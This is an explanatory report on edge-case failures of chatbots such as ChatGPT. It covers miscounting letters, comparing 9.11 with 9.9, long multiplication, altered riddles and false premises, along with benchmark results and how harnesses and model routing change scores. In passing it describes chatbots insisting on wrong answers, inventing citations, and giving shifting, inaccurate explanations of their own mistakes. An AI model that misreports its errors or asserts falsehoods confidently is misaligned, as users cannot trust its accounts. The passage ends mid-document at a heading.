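# Edge-case failures of large language models and how far deployed chatbots have overcome them

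## Brittleness, edge cases and the parts of a chatbot

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a product that a company builds around one or more of these models. In about five years the models went from grade-school sums to open problems in research mathematics, but users kept finding questions that the chatbots got wrong, many of them trivial for a child.

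On 8 July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a voice model called GPT-Live-1. Within a day, as Gizmodo reported in *OpenAI Just Can’t Beat This TikToker*, a TikTok user known as Husk asked it how many times the letter e appears in "seventeen", and it answered two instead of four. On 10 July OpenAI announced that another of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol, had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians had tried to prove since the 1970s. The conjecture is that in almost any network of dots and lines, one can pick a set of loops so that every line lies on exactly two of them.

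The comparison is a little unfair. *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* (Howlett, 2026) reports that OpenAI prompted the model to divide the work among as many as 64 agents (copies of the model working in parallel) and to spend at least eight hours before giving up. The voice model was a different model and answered immediately. But ChatGPT users see one product with one name, so they have little reason to expect that gap.

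LLMs are similarly uneven in advanced mathematics. Days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems in August, the mathematician Timothy Gowers called the results "extraordinarily impressive" in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026). But he doubted that the models were better than all humans at all of mathematics, because if they were, their speed would have let them produce far more results.

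The dispute is over whether developers have removed the easy failures, moved them or hidden them. They may have removed them, so that a model now handles a whole family of questions it used to get wrong. They may only have moved them to similar questions. In April 2026, ChatGPT's official X account announced that ChatGPT could finally count the r's in "strawberry", but TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass…* (2026) reported that users soon found it miscounting "cranberry". Or the product may hide the failures by passing a question to a stronger model or a calculator, which leaves the weakness in the underlying model. The dispute was still unresolved in late November, when *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by the commentator thezvi, reported that OpenAI's newest model solved extremely hard problems but had great difficulty working out what the user wanted.

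### What counts as brittleness

Brittleness is failure on an input that differs only slightly, or irrelevantly, from inputs the system handles well. Identifying it requires comparing at least two cases. A model that counts letters correctly in "strawberry" but not in "cranberry" may be brittle, whereas a wrong count for "seventeen" alone shows only that the model got that word wrong. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) makes the same distinction between poor performance and performance that looks adequate but turns out to be unstable.

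Researchers test for brittleness by taking a question the model answers correctly and applying a perturbation, a controlled change that should either leave the answer the same or alter it in a known way. The perturbations in *Brittlebench* (2026) include typing errors, altered spacing and paraphrase. Other tests swap names or numbers, or add an irrelevant sentence. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) varied only the delimiter, the character that separates one worked example from the next in a prompt, and found a spread of about 46% in the scores of GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. This dependence of accuracy on wording or format is called prompt sensitivity.

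An edge case is an unusual but legitimate input at the margin of what developers trained or tested a system on. In some edge cases, the right answer depends on a hidden constraint, which is an unstated fact. For example, advice to walk to a car wash fails because the car has to be there to be washed. To check whether a model's answer depends on the constraint or the model just tends to recommend driving, researchers remove the constraint and measure how much the choice changes. This change is called selectivity. For counting, they measure counting capacity, the longest run of identical items that a model counts exactly more than half the time. A model may also abstain by declining to answer or saying that the question has no answer, and test designers have to decide how to score that.

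Ignorance is a different fault from brittleness. When a model lacks a fact, rewording the question does not supply it, and the model usually invents an answer. Engadget's *The biggest limitations of ChatGPT* reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT still cited studies that do not exist. But a model can miscount even when it has the information it needs. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026), published by Futurism, describes a clip of Husk's second attempt at "seventeen", in September. ChatGPT's voice mode spelled the word correctly, letter by letter, and then counted three e's instead of four.

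Random error means that the answer varies between runs of the same question. Someone who tries each wording only once can mistake it for brittleness. A deliberate attack differs from an edge case in intent. In a jailbreak, someone writes a prompt to get past a model's safety training, while an edge case can come from a person who just wants to know something. Song and colleagues connect the two, however, by counting susceptibility to jailbreaks among the consequences of inconsistent reasoning about rules and values.

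Even a clean perturbation can leave the cause of a failure unclear. Solving a word problem about the price of eggs requires reading the text, picking out the relevant numbers and multiplying them, and changing a sentence may disrupt any of these steps. *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (2026) raises this problem with earlier work, in which the sensitivity might lie in the core operation being tested or in the skills around it.

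### How a model produces an answer

Before a model processes a sentence, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, chunks of text that are often shorter than a word. Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count*, gives the example of "strawberry" cut into "st", "raw" and "berry". The model receives a code for each chunk but not the letters inside it, which is the usual explanation for why models miscount letters. Yank-Jacobs doubts the version of this explanation that blames unfamiliar tokens, because "strawberry" is so common that its chunks should be familiar however the tokenizer cuts it.

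The evidence is firmer for numbers. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave models from 2025 a hundred random additions at each length from one to a hundred digits. GPT-5's tokenizer splits a long number into groups of three digits, with any leftover digits at the end. GPT-5 was significantly more accurate when the length was a multiple of three, and most of its mistakes came from shifting one number sideways before adding.

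In next-token prediction, the model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. A person adding two numbers starts at the right and carries leftwards, but a model that writes only the answer must write the first digit before it has written any of the columns that determine it. The sum of 4,995 and 5,004 is 9,999, and the sum of 4,996 and 5,004 is 10,000, so changing the last digit of one number can change every digit of the result. Errors at such borderline carries were the other main type that Bie and colleagues found.

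The software usually picks each token at random, with more probable tokens picked more often, a step called sampling. If a model gives "three" a probability of 70%, "two" 25% and "four" 5% when it is about to state a count, repeating the same question will produce different answers. Because each chosen token becomes part of the text that the model continues, one unlucky pick can change everything after it. Sampling may be why TechRadar's reporter got an answer of two when asking how many r's are in "cranberry", which has three, while a screenshot posted by a user on X showed an answer of one. The two may also have had different models or settings, and the screenshot is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

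### Three kinds of training

Developers first train a model on a very large body of text to predict the next token. Scaling means making the model larger and training it on more data with more computation. It adds knowledge and usually raises accuracy across many tasks, without developers having to choose those tasks in advance.

After that stage, a model continues text, and it may respond to a question with more questions. Instruction tuning makes it follow requests. The developer first trains it on example answers. People then compare or score its replies, and further training makes the kinds of reply they rate highly more probable. This second step is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The ratings carry the raters' own preferences into the model, and Song and colleagues report that this can amplify biases the model already picked up from its training text. Raters may also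 prefer a confident answer to an admission of doubt, which is one reason instruction tuning comes up in arguments about errors as well as helpfulness.

Reasoning training teaches a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Mathematics suits this training because a program can check the result. The model attempts a problem many times, the program marks each final answer right or wrong, and the training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that about five years ago an OpenAI model scored 55% on grade-school problems, against 60% for children between nine and twelve, and that by October 2026 an internal OpenAI model had solved several hundred open research problems. Written steps could in principle help with counting letters too, since spelling a word out turns each letter into separate text, but they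 may not fix counting failures in practice.

Current models combine all three kinds of training. In its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement of September 2026, OpenAI credited its flagship to work on "pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". A better score on a new model therefore does not by itself show which kind of training produced it.

### What surrounds the model

A ChatGPT user reaches a model through several layers that the company or another operator controls. One is the system prompt, instructions that the operator places before the user's message and the user usually does not see. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) prints one from a job-interview application. This prompt sets a length of 30 to 60 words for most answers, forbids rounding, and tells the model to ignore prepared replies that do not fit the question. Such a word limit leaves little room for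 written-out reasoning steps.

Another layer determines which model answers and how long it reasons. According to OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, in early December 2026 paying users could choose among levels from Instant to Pro, depending on their plan. With GPT-6 selected, Pro used GPT-6 Astra and every level below it used GPT-6 Sol. Users whose menu already showed GPT-6.2 got that version at the levels below Pro, and anyone who had picked the older GPT-5.6 Sol stayed on it. A user who reached a limit might continue on another model. Free users got a smaller model, and their "Think" button made that model reason for longer without switching to a stronger one, as The Decoder noted in *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT and restricts free users*. OpenAI objected to the word "restricts", saying the small model improved on the previous free default. The Decoder accepted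 this but maintained that free users no longer have any access to OpenAI's frontier reasoning models. It added that many people do not realise this because they assume "ChatGPT is ChatGPT".

Tools are programs that a model can call. A search tool fetches web pages, and a code tool runs short programs and returns the output. In Bie and colleagues' addition tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better with a code tool. The underlying model was no better at addition, but it usually wrote a few lines of Python and let the computer add. It still made some errors when it did not use the tool or copied the result wrongly.

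Voice adds another layer, which OpenAI has redesigned more than once. The original ChatGPT voice feature chained three models, one to transcribe speech, one to compose a reply and one to speak it. The later Advanced Voice Mode used a single model to listen and speak. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes the current design, in which GPT-Live-1 handles the conversation and can delegate harder questions to a text model in the background, which was GPT-5.5 at launch. In Husk's September clip, the chatbot named GPT-6 as its underlying model. According to Landymore, an OpenAI employee replied that GPT-Live-1 had produced the answer without delegating the question.

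Developers can bypass most of these layers through an API, or application programming interface, which lets their own software send text to a specific model and receive its reply. They decide which tools to attach and whether to write a system prompt. In the web interface, the company makes those choices and can change them from week to week. The available models also differ. OpenAI's help page lists GPT-5.6 Terra as available through the API but not selectable in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. GPT-Live-1 reached the API in September, two months after its release in ChatGPT, and OpenAI promised developers more control over how it speaks and acts in *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026). Readers can therefore compare test results only if they know the model, date and access route for each.

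### Why one screenshot proves little

Suppose a model answers a certain question correctly 70% of the time, and each run is independent. A user who tests it once will probably see a correct answer and conclude that the model can do the task. But the chance of ten correct answers in a row is 0.7^10, or about 2.8%. If ten people try the question, at least one will almost certainly get a wrong answer, and people tend to post failures. A screenshot of a success is no better as evidence, since a model that is right only 30% of the time still gives a correct answer about once in every three or four attempts.

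The same multiplication applies within a single long answer. Bie and colleagues found that carrying errors fit a model in which each borderline carry fails independently with probability p, so a sum with n such carries is correct with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. If each carry has a 1% chance of failing, a sum with twenty of them has about an 82% chance of being correct.

Repeated runs also help separate random error from systematic faults. Two models might both score 70% on ten questions, one because it has a 70% chance of getting each question right, and the other because it always gets the same seven right. Ten runs can tell them apart but a single run cannot, and only the second model has particular questions whose wording is worth investigating. For this reason, *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) ran each version of its prompt 20 times. Even that is a rough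 measure, because a model with a true rate of 70% could easily score anywhere from 10 to 18 out of 20.

The strongest systems are still inconsistent. ShellBench, which tests everyday computer tasks such as handling email and calendars, ran every task three times under identical conditions. GPT-6 Astra scored highest but succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which relayed a November 2026 TechCrunch report.

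### Four views of the failures

Some researchers and developers argue that the well-known failures are limited to particular generations of models and disappear as models grow more capable and reason for longer. Sceptics reply that developers fix the famous examples but leave the underlying weakness, which then shows up in new ones. Another concern is that scaling and tuning raise average accuracy but make the remaining errors harder for users to predict. Some critics of the tests argue that faulty questions, rigid scoring and artificial prompts make models look more brittle than they are.

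## Early ChatGPT failures and which of them remain

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and users were soon posting its mistakes on social media. Researchers began recording them more systematically early the next year. Two of the resulting works, a catalogue of failures and a graded mathematics test, provide a baseline for judging later versions.

### An archive of mistakes

*A Categorical Archive of ChatGPT Failures* (Borji, 2023) sorts ChatGPT's mistakes into eleven categories, including reasoning, logic, arithmetic, factual errors, coding and spelling. Most of the examples came from Twitter. Borji wrote some himself and got others from Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who was collecting ChatGPT errors with Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of language models.

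Many of the questions are easy for people. In one reasoning example, ChatGPT could not work out from clues in a short story which of four guests arrived first at a party. In arithmetic, it denied that 103 is prime, claiming that 3 and 101 both divide it. Its factual errors include claiming that an abacus is faster than DNA computing for deep learning, and writing a requested essay about a newly discovered blue wolf without mentioning that no such animal exists.

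The coding results were mixed. Borji altered a published programming puzzle so that ChatGPT was less likely to have seen it, and the program it wrote worked. When he asked for the product of certain numbers instead of their sum, ChatGPT failed twice. Another task was to make up a total from coins worth one and two units, using numbers of each that are as close to equal as possible. For a total of 100, the answer is 34 ones and 33 twos, but ChatGPT's program returns 50 twos and no ones.

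ChatGPT sometimes gave wrong answers even when it could state the relevant facts. When asked whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn, it answered no and then gave the correct densities, about 1.33 grams per cubic centimetre for Jupiter and 0.69 for Saturn.

One pair of questions comes close to testing brittleness. ChatGPT correctly counted five children in a family with four daughters who each have a brother. When Borji then asked about four sons who each have a sister, it answered eight. He took this as a sign that ChatGPT tends to remember things verbatim. But he had also changed the grammar and put the question in the first person ("my dad"), and he gives only one answer to each version, so the rewording or chance could explain the difference.

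An archive like this can show that a failure happened but not how often, because it doesn't count the correct answers that nobody posted. Borji called his categories arbitrary and warned that newer versions might already have overcome some of the failures, as they had in at least one case. An older ChatGPT misread a sentence about a trophy that did not fit in a suitcase, but the version of 30 January 2023 understood it.

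Borji also suggested using the archive both to test models and to generate training data. These uses conflict, because a model trained on the published questions could pass the test without improving on similar ones. He separately recommended keeping some test questions private, since outsiders cannot check what data a model was trained on.

### Graduate mathematics, graded by hand

Frieder, Pinchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical Capabilities of ChatGPT*, assembled their questions first and then graded every answer, good or bad. Their dataset, GHOSTS, contains 709 prompts in six parts:

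- Grad-Text: exercises from university textbooks
- Holes-in-Proofs: proofs with a piece missing
- Olympiad-Problem-Solving: problems from a training book for mathematics competitions
- Symbolic-Integration: integrals
- MATH: a sample from an existing collection of competition questions with short answers
- Search-Engine-Aspects: requests to state a definition, name an object from its description or outline a well-known proof

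The researchers typed each prompt into ChatGPT's web interface because API access was not yet widely available. They started a new session for each prompt and asked no follow-up questions. Those with substantial mathematical training, from master's degrees to professorships, graded the answers from 1 to 5. Their guidelines illustrate the scale with the prime divisors of 111, which are 3 and 37. An answer about another branch of mathematics gets 1, "8 and 6" gets 2, "3 and 6" gets 3, and a fully correct answer gets 5. A mostly correct answer gets 4. The researchers set the pass mark at 3.5, halfway between 5 and 2, the lowest grade for an answer that addressed the question.

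The ChatGPT version of 9 January 2023 averaged 3.20. It did best, averaging 4.30, at naming a mathematical object from its description, which needs recall but no proof. It averaged 2.51 on integrals, where it gave the integral of x²/2 as x³/3 instead of x³/6, for example. Three quarters of its answers to the olympiad problems got a 2, and none got a 5. It earned full marks on 29% of the MATH questions. Its reasoning on the MATH questions was often sound, but a solution usually took several operations in a row, and in most cases it got at least one wrong.

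Frieder and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT was "inconsistently bad" at advanced mathematics. Its grades generally fell as the questions got harder, but it produced a few insightful proofs. When filling gaps in proofs, it sometimes did complicated algebra easily and at other times could not rearrange simple terms. Its mistakes did not seem to depend on how complex the expression was. It almost never expressed doubt, so a student could not tell a wrong proof from a right one by its tone.

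OpenAI advertised the next version, dated 30 January, as having better mathematical abilities. It averaged 3.29. About as many answers earned a 4 as before, but fewer than half of those were to questions that had earned a 4 before. Since ChatGPT's answers vary from run to run, much of this difference could be due to chance.

GPT-4, released in March 2023, was a clearer improvement. Frieder and colleagues tested it on miniGHOSTS, a set of 170 prompts chosen so that ChatGPT's grades had the same average and spread as on the full set. GPT-4 averaged 4.15 and got full marks on 70% of the MATH questions. It failed on the olympiad problems and on a chapter of graduate-level functional analysis, and it still made mistakes in seemingly simple calculations. It averaged 3.50 on integrals, but there were only ten questions, so regrading a single answer from 2 to 5 would have raised the average by 0.3.

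Grading by hand introduces its own errors. Frieder and colleagues include among ChatGPT's best answers one that gives eight solutions to the equation cos(x/4) = cos x between 0 and 24π. There are twenty, because fourteen multiples of 8π/5 and eight multiples of 8π/3 fall in that range, and two numbers are multiples of both. A second assessor reviewed only a small random sample from each part.

Those scores are out of date, since OpenAI's models were proving open conjectures by 2026. It is less clear whether the small mistakes have also disappeared, and three of them became famous enough that people keep checking for them.

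### Counting the letters in a word

Borji's archive already included errors about the letters in words. Asked where the "o" is in "strengths", ChatGPT placed it between the e and the n. It also agreed that the letters of "hey, can you help me?" could spell "hello", using each letter once, although that sentence has only one l. The best-known question of this kind, how many r's are in "strawberry", spread in 2024. Chatbots often answered two.

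A model that receives "strawberry" as the tokens "st", "raw" and "berry" can count the r's only if it has learned from its training text how each token is spelled. It then has to add up the r's in the three tokens (none, one and two). If it answers immediately, it must do all this without writing out any steps. The wrong answer "two" may come from discussions of spelling, where people usually ask whether the end of the word has one r or two, but this is a guess.

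If the model spells the word out first, it only has to keep a tally. It can still miscount, and long runs of one repeated letter are even harder.

Gizmodo reported in July 2026 that most AI models could now answer the "strawberry" question correctly, but wondered whether they could count the letters or had just been trained to avoid the embarrassment. The wrong counts for "cranberry" that followed ChatGPT's announcement in April suggest that at least that version had not learned to count letters in general. GPT-Live-1 still got the original "strawberry" question wrong when a user on X asked it.

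### Misspelling in voice mode

On 12 April 2026 Husk posted a video in which ChatGPT's voice mode insists that "December" contains an x. The evidence for this failure is thin. The Poke's *This video of ChatGPT insisting that ‘December’ is spelt with X* is a humour-site post that embeds the clip and collects replies, including one from a user who reported the same thing. The post does not name the model, but the clip predates GPT-Live-1, so it must show the older voice system.

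The "seventeen" clip of 13 September has better support, because Futurism also described it and reported OpenAI's reply. One of the comments collected in The Poke's *This hilarious video of ChatGPT’s struggle to spell ‘Seventeen’* quotes the chatbot as counting "E, that's three. E, that's still three." If the quotation is accurate, the chatbot counted the third e but not the fourth. In July it had answered "two" to the same question. Gizmodo and Fanpage.it's *Il creator Husk sta già stressando il nuovo modello vocale di OpenAI* both report that answer, but both describe Husk's own video, so neither is an independent test.

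These clips are anecdotes, and viewers cannot tell how many correct answers Husk left out. He is a comedian with about two million followers, and CzechCrunch's *Baví miliony lidí tím, jak zesměšňuje AI* describes his videos as sketches in which he asks chatbots absurd questions with a straight face.

The companies' own statements are stronger evidence. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, watched another Husk clip, in which voice mode claimed to have timed a run. Landymore's *Sam Altman Watches Awkwardly As He’s Shown Bizarre ChatGPT Issue* reports that Altman called it a "known issue" that might take another year to fix, said the voice model had no tool for starting a timer, and promised to "add the intelligence into the voice models". Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026) reports that when GPT-Live-1 came out in July, executives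 acknowledged that voice mode had limited users because it did not draw on OpenAI's best text models.

GPT-Live-1 can delegate to one of those models only if it detects that a question requires it. It did not in the September clip, perhaps because a question about spelling looks easy. Free users also get a smaller version, GPT-Live-1 mini, by default (Quartz, 2026), so two people who ask ChatGPT's voice mode the same question may be talking to different models.

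Other companies' voice products make similar mistakes. Nuance Labs, which introduced a talking avatar called Emma in November 2026, has acknowledged that Emma has difficulty counting letters in words, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Avatar 'Emma' Melts Down Into Screams and Laughter*. The company's acknowledgment is better evidence than a viral clip, but it doesn't include an error rate.

Upworthy's *Comedian Husk asks his AI tutor how many ‘E’s are in ‘seventeen.’* transcribes a separate Husk video in which an AI tutor spells "seventeen" as S-E-V-E-E-N and counts three e's, which is correct for that misspelling. The tutor later spells the word properly but still gives three, so the misspelling alone does not explain the wrong count.

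### Comparing 9.11 with 9.9

In 2024 users also found that several chatbots said 9.11 was larger than 9.9. Tokenizers often split both numbers at the decimal point, giving the model 9, a point and 11 for one, and 9, a point and 9 for the other. If the model then compares the parts after the point as whole numbers, it wrongly picks 9.11 because 11 is larger than 9. The first digit after the point counts tenths, so 9.9 is nine tenths above 9, while 9.11 is only a little over one tenth above it.

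Treating the digits after the point as a whole number is correct in other settings. Version 9.11 of a program comes after version 9.9, and sections of a manual follow the same order. Training text contains all of these uses, and a short question may not make clear which one applies. A model that states its answer first may then write an explanation to fit it. Writing 9.9 as 9.90 before comparing, or subtracting one number from the other, avoids the problem.

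It is harder to tell whether chatbots still fail here than it is for letters. A chatbot that gets the famous pair right today may have been trained on it, because the pair has been online for two years. A proper test would use many new pairs, such as 7.13 and 7.8, and ask about each several times, both as decimals and as software versions.

Bie and colleagues found sideways shifts in GPT-5's additions, which is indirect evidence that models still confuse the places of digits. This makes errors with unfamiliar decimals plausible, but addition is a different task.

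### Multiplying long numbers

Borji records that ChatGPT gave 164,079,320 for the product of 16, 38, 42, 22, 20 and 19. The correct answer is 213,480,960. ChatGPT's number has the right length and the right final zero, but every other digit is wrong. It is also not divisible by 3, as any multiple of 42 must be. The answer is plausible in size but is not the result of multiplying these numbers.

Doing the calculation on paper shows why this happens. To multiply 347 by 286, a person works out 347 × 6 = 2,082, 347 × 80 = 27,760 and 347 × 200 = 69,400, and adds them to get 99,242. The final digit is easy because it depends only on 7 × 6, but the first digit can depend on every digit of both numbers. For example, changing 286 to 289 changes the answer to 100,283, which has a different first digit and is one digit longer.

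As with addition, a model that writes only the answer has to begin with the first digit. Multiplying two three-digit numbers requires nine products of single digits, and multiplying two ten-digit numbers requires a hundred, but the model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token it writes. If the numbers are long enough, it can't do all the work before it writes the first digit.

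Writing out the partial products spreads the work over many tokens and lets the model refer back to earlier results, but it also creates more chances for a mistake. Frieder and colleagues found that when ChatGPT made an algebraic mistake, it usually carried it through the rest of the calculation. They also asked for step-by-step work, or stated the task more explicitly, on about a fifth of the olympiad problems. ChatGPT then made fewer wrong statements and computations but more errors in logic, and its average grade improved only slightly.

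A code tool is the more reliable remedy, as it was for Gemini 2.5 Pro in Bie and colleagues' addition tests. Multiplying long numbers by hand involves a lot of addition, so models that misalign digits when adding probably can't multiply long numbers reliably without written steps or a tool. When a chatbot gives a correct product, users can't tell from the answer alone whether the model worked through written steps or ran a program.

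### Altered riddles and false premises

Some of the archive's other failures have survived in a similar form. For SlashGear's *4 Simple Questions ChatGPT Still Can't Answer*, a journalist tried to trip up ChatGPT when GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, was current. Wrong word counts and invented sources had been common a year earlier but no longer seemed to be. However, Engadget was still reporting made-up citations in November 2026.

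ChatGPT still made mistakes on riddles with a changed detail. In one, a man says of another, "That man's father is my father's son". The traditional version adds that the speaker has no brothers or sisters, so the other man must be his son. The journalist left that line out, so the other man could also be his nephew, but ChatGPT answered that he was the son and wrongly insisted that he could not be a nephew.

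Another example is weaker because ChatGPT's answer works, as the journalist conceded. The journalist gave it the riddle of the two guards, one of whom always lies, but told it which guard was honest. ChatGPT still suggested the traditional solution of asking what the other guard would say, although it is simpler to ask the honest guard directly.

ChatGPT also accepted false premises. When asked why two characters hug at the end of the film *The Breakfast Club*, it explained what the hug meant, although the hug never happens. It also wrote five character sketches for the four sisters in *Little Women*, treating Meg and Margaret as different people. It did correct well-known misconceptions, such as the common misspelling of the Berenstain Bears. The journalist suspected that it mainly missed misconceptions that people had not discussed much online.

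When asked to explain the mistake, ChatGPT first attributed it to its own memory, then called the hug a common false memory among viewers, and later withdrew that explanation too. The article gives neither the failure rate for each question nor the reasoning level ChatGPT was using, so it shows that these failures still occurred in the consumer product but not how common they were.

| Failure | First record | Likely cause | Latest evidence |
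|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters in text | Borji, 2023 (letter positions); "strawberry", 2024 | The model receives tokens, not letters | Most models right on "strawberry" by July 2026 (Gizmodo); ChatGPT wrong on "cranberry" in April 2026 (TechRadar) |
| Spelling and counting aloud | Husk's "December" clip, April 2026 | The voice model answers at once and does not delegate | GPT-Live-1 in ChatGPT voice mode counted three e's in "seventeen", September 2026 (anecdote) |
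| Comparing 9.11 with 9.9 | Users' posts, 2024 | Digits after the point treated as a whole number | Unsettled for current chatbots; GPT-5 still misaligned digits when adding (Bie and colleagues) |
| Long multiplication | Borji, 2023 | Too much work before the first digit | Indirect: Gemini 2.5 Pro added far better with a code tool (Bie and colleagues) |
| Altered riddles | Borji, 2023 | Recall of the familiar version | ChatGPT still failed when GPT-5.2 was current (SlashGear, informal test) |

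## The view that better models are removing the failures

GPT-4, released in March 2023, did far better on Frieder and colleagues' mathematics questions than the January 2023 version of ChatGPT. Some developers and evaluators see this as the usual pattern. People find something that chatbots cannot do, some of them call it a basic limit of the technology, and one or two generations later the models can do it. On this view, the mistakes that users still post online are among a shrinking number of remaining failures.

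### What instruction tuning first achieved

The argument predates ChatGPT. In early 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI introduced InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They tuned GPT-3, a 2020 model, on example answers and rankings from about 40 contractors. Contractors then compared the original and tuned models' replies to the same requests, mostly from customers using OpenAI's API.

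Contractors preferred the full-size tuned model to the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and about 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. They even preferred a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original, which had 175 billion. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only the text supplied, the tuned models made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

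This was early evidence that a change in training can remove failures that remain after a hundredfold increase in model size. But most of that evidence is about which reply people prefer, and a model can win most of those comparisons and still fail when someone rewords the request. The tuning also lowered scores on some reading-comprehension and translation tests, though the team reduced this loss by mixing in more of the original kind of training.

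Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that InstructGPT still made simple mistakes. When they asked it why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it gave reasons. Nearly four years later, ChatGPT was still explaining a hug that never happens in *The Breakfast Club*, so at least this kind of failure has persisted through several generations of models.

### Everyday trick questions

SimpleBench is a multiple-choice test about space, time, social situations and trick wording that requires no specialist knowledge. Its creator, Philip, who runs the YouTube channel AI Explained, wrote in *Simple Bench* in 2024 that people could score over 90% while leading models got less than half the questions right. He called the gap a "reasoning deficit". He kept the questions private so that models could not learn the answers in training, which makes a rising score better evidence of progress than a correct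 letter count for "strawberry".

According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, the test has 213 questions with six options each, and a model's score is its average over five runs. Guessing would score about 17%, and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 17.8%. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, reached 41.7% that autumn. On the leaderboard that SimpleBench published in November 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 62.4% and the new Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4%. The accompanying text still said that "fundamental limitations remain".

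Anthropic's Claude Fable then scored 81.9%, according to SimpleBench. A newsletter by Doroshenko dates this to June 2026 and gives the previous best score as 79.6%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The leading models' share of wrong answers fell from 58% to 18% in under two years.

The human average on SimpleBench is 83.7%. The benchmark's page long stated that people outperformed every model tested, but by 21 November 2026 that claim was crossed out. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) reproduces a leaderboard from 8 September on which Claude Fable 5.1 scores 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra 83.6%. Tabbit, which makes a web browser, marks these figures as unverified.

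Such small differences make it hard to tell whether models have overtaken people. Only nine people took the test, and Tabbit reports that each answered 25 questions. These 225 answers give the human average a margin of error of about five percentage points, before allowing for differences between the nine people. The standard prompt also includes the line "you always pick the most realistic answer", a hint that ordinary users do not give.

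The best score is also a poor guide to how any particular chatbot performs. When Gemini 3 Pro reached 76.4%, GPT-5.1 scored 53.2%, slightly below the 56.7% of its predecessor, GPT-5, with both GPT models on a high reasoning setting.

### Research mathematics

FrontierMath is a collection of difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Its hardest part, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which means it missed one problem in a set of about forty.

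The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch corrected errors affecting 42% of the problems across all tiers and reduced Tier 4 to 43 problems. A model with the right answer gets no credit if the official answer is wrong, so the corrections may account for some of the rise. They cannot account for most of it, because a perfect model would still have scored about 58% if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right.

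Comparisons on the corrected set avoid this difficulty. OpenAI lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.0% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 87.8%, so Astra was clearly ahead of other recent models. Google's smaller Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 36.6%, which would have been a record a year earlier.

### Why GPT-6 Astra has two ARC-AGI-3 scores

The ARC Prize Foundation designs tests of how well AI systems handle unfamiliar problems. In its ARC-AGI-2 test, a model studies a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* reports that OpenAI's score rose from 17.6% with GPT-5.1 Thinking to 52.9% with GPT-5.2 Thinking, released four weeks later. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 95.0%, according to OpenAI.

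ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, guess the goal and plan a route to it. Human testers had shown that every game could be solved, but every leading model scored below 1% when the benchmark launched in March 2026, R&D World reported. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.50%.

Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference comes from the harness, the software that runs a model through a test. Each game takes many turns, so the harness calls the model repeatedly. On each call, the model has access only to the information from earlier calls that the harness passes back to it.

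With ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only notes that it had chosen to write down. The Provider Adapter harness used OpenAI's own features, which preserved the model's hidden reasoning from earlier calls and condensed long conversations to make them fit. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
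|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures are therefore the best results in their respective columns, and they come from different effort levels. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies on equal terms, so 62.7% is the figure to compare with March's 0.50%.

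The right-hand column of the table gives some support to the view that better systems are removing the failures. Much of what looked like weak reasoning went away when the model could keep its earlier thoughts. But a model's apparent ability can also depend heavily on the harness, the software around it. At low effort, the same model solved nearly everything with one harness and less than a fifth with the other.

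ARC Prize's staff also had to give up their prediction, made before the test launched, that AI systems would need more moves than people even when they solved a game. With the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize called this "meaningful progress towards generalization" but said it was not claiming that Astra was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to learn any human skill as efficiently as a person. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people ask chatbots to do.

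### Extending the trend to everyday mistakes

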